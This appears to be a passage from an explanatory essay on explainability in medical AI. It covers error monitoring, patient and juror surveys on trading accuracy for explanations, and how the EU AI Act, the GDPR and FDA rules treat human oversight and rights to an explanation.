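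A shared registry could reduce the problem of small numbers. If 20 hospitals of equal size pooled their results, they would collect 8,600 verified patients in a twentieth of the time. Pooling works best for faults that affect every hospital. If sensitivity fell from 90% to 80% at only one of the 20, the combined figure would fall only to 89.5%, so the registry would also have to report each hospital separately. FAMOS is a proposed federated service for monitoring across hospitals, in which patient data can stay where they are. Its developers have so far tested it only in computer simulations.

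### What an error rate can't tell the hospital

Monitoring mainly protects later patients. If a hospital discovers in March that its AI has missed thin bleeds since a new scanner arrived in January, it can stop using the AI on that scanner and recheck the earlier scans, which may still help some of those patients. But when the AI flags the scan of a man waiting in the emergency department with a headache, the radiologist can learn from monitoring only what share of the AI's flags are correct, not whether this one is or why he should stay.

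Even to protect later patients, the hospital has to know why the error rate rose. *PRIME 2.0* recommends finding the precise cause before changing the model, and *High Time for Pathology AI* warns against retraining automatically after every shift in the data. Retraining can make matters worse if the cause is treatment feedback. In the earlier example, half as many flagged patients deteriorated once doctors treated them. A model retrained on those records could learn that such patients have half the risk and stop flagging them. Doctors would then stop treating them, and more would deteriorate again. In much the same way, the pneumonia network learned that asthma was safe.

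Comparing error rates between groups often helps narrow down the cause of the errors. If nearly all the missed bleeds come from one scanner, the hospital can act without knowing how the network processes that scanner's images. But this works only for features that someone has recorded. If the misses come from several scanners and patients of all ages, the error rates don't narrow down the cause any further, and an engineer might examine heat maps of the missed scans for something they have in common. Adebayo and colleagues found that such methods often fail when the tester doesn't already know what to look for, so the engineer may still not find the cause.

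Fang and colleagues used another kind of explanation to find out what made their monitors agree with the AI. Radiologists and researchers labelled 281 scans with features such as the volume of the bleed and the rotation of the head. The team trained a separate model to predict agreement from these features and used Shapley analysis to calculate how much each feature contributed. For patients with a bleed, volume mattered most, and large bleeds produced the most agreement. A hospital could apply the same method to its AI's errors and learn, for example, that it should have a radiologist recheck scans for small bleeds. But the method can rank only the features that people thought to label, so it would miss a cause such as a streak left by one scanner if nobody had labelled it.

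## What patients ask for and what the law requires

Survey results differ on whether patients would give up accuracy to get an explanation. In some surveys, patients give explanations several times as much weight as accuracy, while in others almost everyone picks the most accurate system. In Europe, a patient may have a legal right to an explanation if an AI prioritizes their emergency call, but not if it reads their scan.

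### A choice experiment in Denmark

Ploug, Sundby and colleagues (2021), in *Population Preferences for Performance and Explainability of Artificial Intelligence in Health Care*, asked 1,027 Danish adults which AI systems they would want a hospital to use for their own diagnosis or treatment. Each person made 12 choices, each time picking one of three invented systems or none. The systems differed in six features, and the choices show how much weight each feature carried:

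| Feature | Share of total weight |
|---|---|
| Whether the physician or the system is responsible for the decision | 46.8% |
| How well someone can explain the decision | 27.3% |
| Whether anyone has tested the system for discrimination | 14.8% |
| How the system performs compared with a physician | 6.6% |
| Whether it suggests diagnoses or treatments | 3.0% |
| Whether the hospital uses it for very severe diseases | 1.5% |

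The experiment also produced a score for each version of a feature, and these scores can be added up to compare whole systems. Making a physician responsible for the decision scores 1.90, and making the system responsible scores −1.90. A decision as explainable as a physician's scores 1.11, a less explainable one −0.27, and one with no explanation −0.84. With everything else equal, an unexplained system with a physician responsible totals 1.06, while a fully explained system that bears responsibility totals −0.79. On average, these Danes would rather give up the explanation than the physician's responsibility. That favours human review, although a physician can be responsible for a decision without having checked it carefully.

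Compared with no explanation, one that falls short of a physician's adds 0.57 to the score, about as much as replacing a system that equals physicians with one that is significantly better (0.59). Matching a physician's explanation adds another 1.38. If people regard a heat map as the weaker kind of explanation, it adds less than a third as much as an explanation that matches a physician's.

*Attitudes Towards the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare* (Toh, Chan and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiment with 596 people in Singapore. Responsibility again carried the most weight (31.5%), followed by explainability (27.7%). The quality of the system's suggestions carried only about 9%.

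### Two citizens' juries in England

Jurors in Manchester and Coventry reached nearly the opposite conclusion. In February 2019, two groups of 18 people spent five days hearing expert witnesses and discussing whether AI systems should explain themselves even if that makes them less accurate. van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021), in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*, report how the 36 jurors voted on four uses of AI:

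| System | Stroke diagnosis | Kidney transplant matching | Job recruitment | Criminal justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate than human experts, full explanation | 0 | 1 | 7 | 15 |
| As accurate as human experts, partial explanation | 5 | 2 | 20 | 13 |
| More accurate than human experts, no explanation | 31 | 33 | 9 | 8 |

For stroke diagnosis, 86% of jurors chose the most accurate system, and for kidney transplants, 92% did. Jurors said accuracy would save lives and avoid wasting organs, and that stroke patients seldom ask how doctors reached the diagnosis. A rejected job applicant, by contrast, could use an explanation to do better next time. Some jurors worried about medical black boxes. One group asked who would be responsible for a fatal misdiagnosis, and one juror feared doctors would follow an unexplained machine even when it was wrong.

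The choice of witnesses may partly explain the difference between medicine and the other fields. In the medical scenarios, jurors heard from a kidney patient waiting for a donor and a support worker from a stroke charity. In the other scenarios, they heard from recruiters and criminal justice experts, who would use the systems rather than be subject to them.

### How the question shapes the answer

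The Danish survey never offered a system that was worse than a physician. Ploug and colleagues thought hospitals were unlikely to introduce one, and acknowledge that including one would probably have changed the weight of performance. The reason lies in how such experiments calculate weight:

weight of a feature = (score of its best version − score of its worst version) / sum of these differences for all features.

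Leaving out a feature's worst version makes the feature look less important. An American experiment shows how large this effect can be. Bracic, Spector-Bagdady and colleagues (2026), in *Factors for Patient Trust and Acceptance of Medical Artificial Intelligence*, had 3,000 adults choose between pairs of visits in which an AI would diagnose a rash from a photograph. People were 18.4 percentage points more likely to choose a visit if a clinician was present. Compared with a visit where the AI was worse than a general practitioner, they were 19.1 points more likely to choose one where it was as good as a general practitioner, and 32.5 points more likely to choose one where it was better than a specialist.

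Performance mattered more than the clinician. But if Bracic and colleagues had left out the AI that performed worse than a general practitioner, the largest difference in performance would have been worth only 13.4 points, and the clinician would have seemed more important.

The juries had the reverse problem, because the only fully explained system they could choose was worse than human experts. Their votes are strong evidence that people won't accept a poor diagnosis to get an explanation, but weaker evidence about whether they would accept a small loss of accuracy.

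The largest survey also didn't specify how much accuracy patients would lose by choosing an explainable AI. *Multinational Attitudes Toward AI in Health Care and Diagnostics Among Hospital Patients* (Busch, Hoffmann and colleagues, 2025) reports on questionnaires collected in 2023 from 13,806 patients at 74 hospitals in 43 countries. One question asked patients to choose between an AI with "a high degree of accuracy" whose decisions people could follow and one with "a higher accuracy" whose decisions they could not. About 70% of those who answered chose the first. The survey used a convenience sample of patients who happened to be at the hospitals, so it doesn't represent any country's population.

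Someone could agree with both the jurors and these patients. If the explained system is right for 95% of patients and the unexplained one for 96%, choosing the explained system means ten more errors per 1,000 patients. If the figures are 75% and 95%, it means 200 more. A patient might accept ten extra errors per 1,000 to get an explanation but refuse 200, and neither study shows the most he would accept.

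Asking people about explanations without mentioning a trade-off gives a third kind of result. *Public attitudes value interpretability but prioritize accuracy in Artificial Intelligence* (Nussberger, Luo and colleagues, 2022) reports seven studies with 2,475 people. In the first, participants rated how important it was for various AI systems to be explainable "even if it performs accurately", and the typical rating was four out of five. People cared most about explanations when the stakes were high or the AI was allocating something scarce. In those same situations, they put accuracy first when having an explanation meant less accuracy.

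Medical patients don't always follow that pattern. *Toward trustworthy healthcare AI* describes a dermatology survey, also based on trade-offs, in which patients gave explainability more weight than diagnostic accuracy (26.6% against 20.6%). According to the same review, about 42% said they would not rely on an AI if neither they nor their clinician could trace its decisions.

### Patients' views on second opinions

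Patients generally favor being assessed by both a doctor and an AI, especially if the doctor comes last. In *Patient perspectives on the use of artificial intelligence in prostate cancer diagnosis*, 79% of respondents wanted a computer to give a second opinion after a radiologist's diagnosis, and 91% wanted a radiologist to give one after a computer's. Only 15% would let the AI decide alone, even if it was highly certain. Busch and colleagues found that 73% of the patients they surveyed wanted physicians and AI to make the diagnosis together, with the physician deciding. Nine studies in the review *Patient Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Care* had similar results.

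Yet in *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 63% of 524 respondents said that for a complex diagnosis they would most trust a doctor working alone. 27% chose a doctor who makes the diagnosis and then uses AI to confirm it, and 8% chose an AI whose diagnosis a doctor then reviews. The word "confirm" may have made the AI sound like a formality. The question also didn't say how accurate each arrangement was, although in the Swedish and German screening studies, radiologists working with AI found more cancers than radiologists alone.

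None of these surveys asked patients to choose between a second opinion and an explanation. A suitable question would describe two equally accurate systems, one that explains its diagnoses and one whose diagnoses are all checked by an independent doctor. The Danish preference for a responsible physician suggests many people would choose the second, but a respondent might want a physician to be responsible without wanting an independent check, or the reverse.

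The American experiment tested other substitutes for an explanation. Approval by the FDA and certification by the Mayo Clinic each made people 11 points more likely to choose a visit, compared with 8 points for certification by the local hospital. They valued local certification least, even though a system that works well in one hospital may fail in another.

### What clinicians say in interviews

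Clinicians presumably want reasons most when an AI contradicts them, because they then have to decide whether to change their minds, but interviews support this only indirectly. *Stakeholder perspectives towards diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Kuo, Freethy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 44 qualitative studies. One of these studied 14 radiologists at a German hospital who used an AI to diagnose strokes. Some evaluated the AI's result whether it confirmed or contradicted theirs, others used it more when it confirmed their findings, and a third group saw no benefit in it.

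The radiologists who valued confirmation from AI are at the greatest risk of having it confirm a mistake, and in those cases they would not want an explanation. Demand for explanations is therefore a poor guide to where explanations would prevent harm.

Agreement also affects whether people trust a system. *Stakeholder Criteria for Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Based Computer Perception Tools* (Rai, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) reports interviews with 80 people, including 20 clinicians, about tools that infer mental states from phones and wearable sensors. Eight clinicians said they would trust outputs that matched other sources they trusted, and six said they would trust outputs that fitted their own beliefs and experience. Six wanted clear criteria for how the tool classified patients, but only one asked to see which variables had contributed to an output. Rai and colleagues warn that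 people who judge a tool by whether it agrees with them may overvalue outputs that confirm their assumptions.

In *Exploring the Views of Dermatologists, General Practitioners, and Melanographers*, a few experienced clinicians said they consulted an AI when they still couldn't decide whether a mole was a melanoma. They disagreed about whether this was like asking an expert or a less experienced colleague. That matters if the AI gives no reasons, because its reputation is then the clinicians' only guide to how far to change their minds.

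### Which medical systems the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act imposes its main duties on "high-risk" systems. A medical system can be high-risk because it is a product, such as a medical device, that EU safety law already requires an outside body to assess. Most diagnostic software meets this condition, including a system that looks for bleeding on head scans. A medical system can also be high-risk because it has a use listed in Annex III of the Act, such as classifying emergency calls or triaging emergency patients.

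| | Head-scan system | Emergency-call or triage system |
|---|---|---|
| Article 13: users can interpret the output | Yes | Yes |
| Article 14: human oversight | Yes | Yes |
| Article 14: two people must confirm the output | No | No |
| Article 86: patient can demand an explanation | No | Yes |
| Articles 13 and 14 apply from | 2 August 2028 | 2 December 2027 |

The original Act set start dates of August 2026 for Annex III and August 2027 for products, but the EU postponed both in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. The package took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from the postponed duties, so it is less clear whether patients must also wait for the right it gives them.

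In December 2025, the European Commission proposed a separate reform of medical device law that would move devices to a part of the Act where Articles 13 and 14 no longer apply to them directly.

It can be hard to tell which of the two columns a case belongs in. If the hospital uses the head-scan system only to detect bleeds, the man with the headache has no claim under Article 86. If it also uses the flags to decide which emergency patients a doctor sees first, he could argue that the system performs triage.

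### Interpretable outputs and human oversight

Article 13 requires developers to make a high-risk system transparent enough for its users to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must describe the system's accuracy, its known limits and, "where applicable", its ability to provide information that helps explain an output.

Freyer and colleagues read this strictly, as requiring interpretable design or post hoc explanations. But the words "where applicable" allow a looser reading, in which a radiologist can interpret a flag if she knows that half of such flags are correct and that the system often misses thin rims of blood. Courts have not chosen between these readings because the duty does not apply yet.

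Outcome monitoring could supply much of what Article 13 requires under the looser interpretation, but not under the stricter one, because an error rate doesn't explain any particular output. A second opinion doesn't fit either interpretation well, because it shows the radiologist whether another reader agrees but not what the first system's output means.

Human review comes closest to satisfying Article 14 of the EU AI Act. The people who oversee a system must be aware of automation bias and able to understand the system's limits, watch for faults, interpret its outputs, overrule it and stop it. A second AI can't take their place, because the Act requires oversight by people.

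Article 14 requires oversight to match the risk, the system's autonomy and the setting, but it doesn't require a doctor to check every output. A hospital might argue that an AI may clear normal chest X-rays alone if radiologists recheck a sample and can switch the AI off. Monitoring would then provide part of the oversight. A hospital that relies on clinicians to review each case can't assume they will catch the errors, since experiments show that clinicians often adopt an AI's mistakes.

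The Act requires a double check in one field, the remote identification of people from biometric data, such as matching a face on camera to a database. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions for police and border control. Both people know what the system found, so their checks are not second opinions in the strict sense. Kempt and Nagel's rule of disagreement would therefore be a hospital's own policy, not a way of meeting this requirement.

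### The right to an explanation under Article 86

Article 86 gives people a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies when the decision significantly affects them and they believe it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. Suppose an AI rates a man's emergency call as not urgent, the dispatcher accepts the rating, and the ambulance arrives late. The man could ask the emergency service what part the AI played and why his call was given low priority.

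Article 86 requires an explanation of the decision, which may be easier to give than an explanation of the model. If the dispatcher had her own reasons, such as the caller's calm breathing, the service could give those and add that the AI had agreed. Human review, or a second opinion from a person, can therefore help satisfy the article by recording reasons. If the dispatcher merely followed the AI's rating, the service can describe the AI's role but may have little to say about the main elements of the decision. A low error rate would not explain those elements, and neither would a second AI that gave the same rating without reasons.

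### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies. Article 22 restricts decisions that a machine makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. If such a decision uses health data, the hospital needs the patient's explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

Human review can keep a diagnosis outside Article 22 if the review is real, which European data protection authorities take to mean that the reviewer has the authority and competence to change the result. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a score can itself count as an automated decision if another company relies heavily on it. A patient whose doctors nearly always follow an AI's output could argue by analogy that the AI made the decision. An AI that clears chest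 X-rays with no doctor involved would be a clearer case of automated decision-making.

In the first study by Nussberger and colleagues, participants rated explanations about equally important whether the AI made the decision or only advised a person. Under the GDPR, however, that difference can determine whether the patient has a right to an explanation.

Lawyers long disputed whether the GDPR contained a right to explanation. Blackman and Veerapen list whether explanation is a legal duty or only good practice among the main disagreements in their review, and van der Veer and colleagues note that the phrase "right to explanation" appears only in a non-binding recital. But the GDPR does entitle people subject to automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Ploug and colleagues observed in 2021 that this could mean anything from a notice that a computer was involved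 to a full account of every step.

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held in February 2025 that she could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would meet that requirement, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides what the customer may see.

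The seizure score described at the beginning could easily meet that standard. A hospital could tell a patient with three points that without her earlier seizure she would have two, and her estimated risk would be 27% instead of 50%. But if a neural network flags a patient's head scan, telling her that a slightly darker patch in the image would have removed the flag may not help her.

When Article 22 applies, a patient can also demand human intervention and contest the decision. These rights resemble the right to a second opinion that Ploug and Holm propose, but they cover far fewer diagnoses. The patient still has the right to information, so a hospital can't offer a second physician in place of the explanation. Giving the patient only monitoring results would not be enough either, because they don't describe how the system used that patient's data.

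### The American test for software that clinicians can check

American law uses explainability mainly to decide which software the FDA regulates. Under the 21st Century Cures Act of 2016, software that supports clinical decisions is not a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images, signals or patterns from devices that record signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information, such as a patient's records or clinical guidelines.
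- It supports or gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not have to rely primarily on them.

A program that calculates a seizure score by adding points for findings a doctor types in might meet the conditions. The head-scan system fails the first condition because it analyses images, so it remains a device however clear its explanations are.

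The FDA revised its guidance on this test in January 2026. It wants developers to describe in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how they tested it. The agency had tended to treat software that offers a single recommendation as a device, but it now does not intend to enforce the device rules against such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. Software for urgent decisions is still unlikely to pass, because the clinician may not have time to review the basis for the recommendation.

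Human review alone doesn't satisfy the fourth condition, because a doctor may be able to see and overrule a recommendation without being able to review its basis. A matching second opinion or a record of good outcomes doesn't reveal that basis either.

Software that fails the test can still reach the market, but the FDA regulates it as a device. Developers can seek authorisation for a black box by providing evidence that it is safe and effective. For these systems, testing and monitoring can legally replace the explanation that software needs to stay outside the FDA's control.

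The FDA's test also doesn't settle whether a doctor was negligent to follow the software, or what she must tell the patient. Van der Veer and colleagues point out that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles an American who is refused a loan to specific reasons. The test gives the man with the headache no comparable right to learn why an AI flagged his scan.
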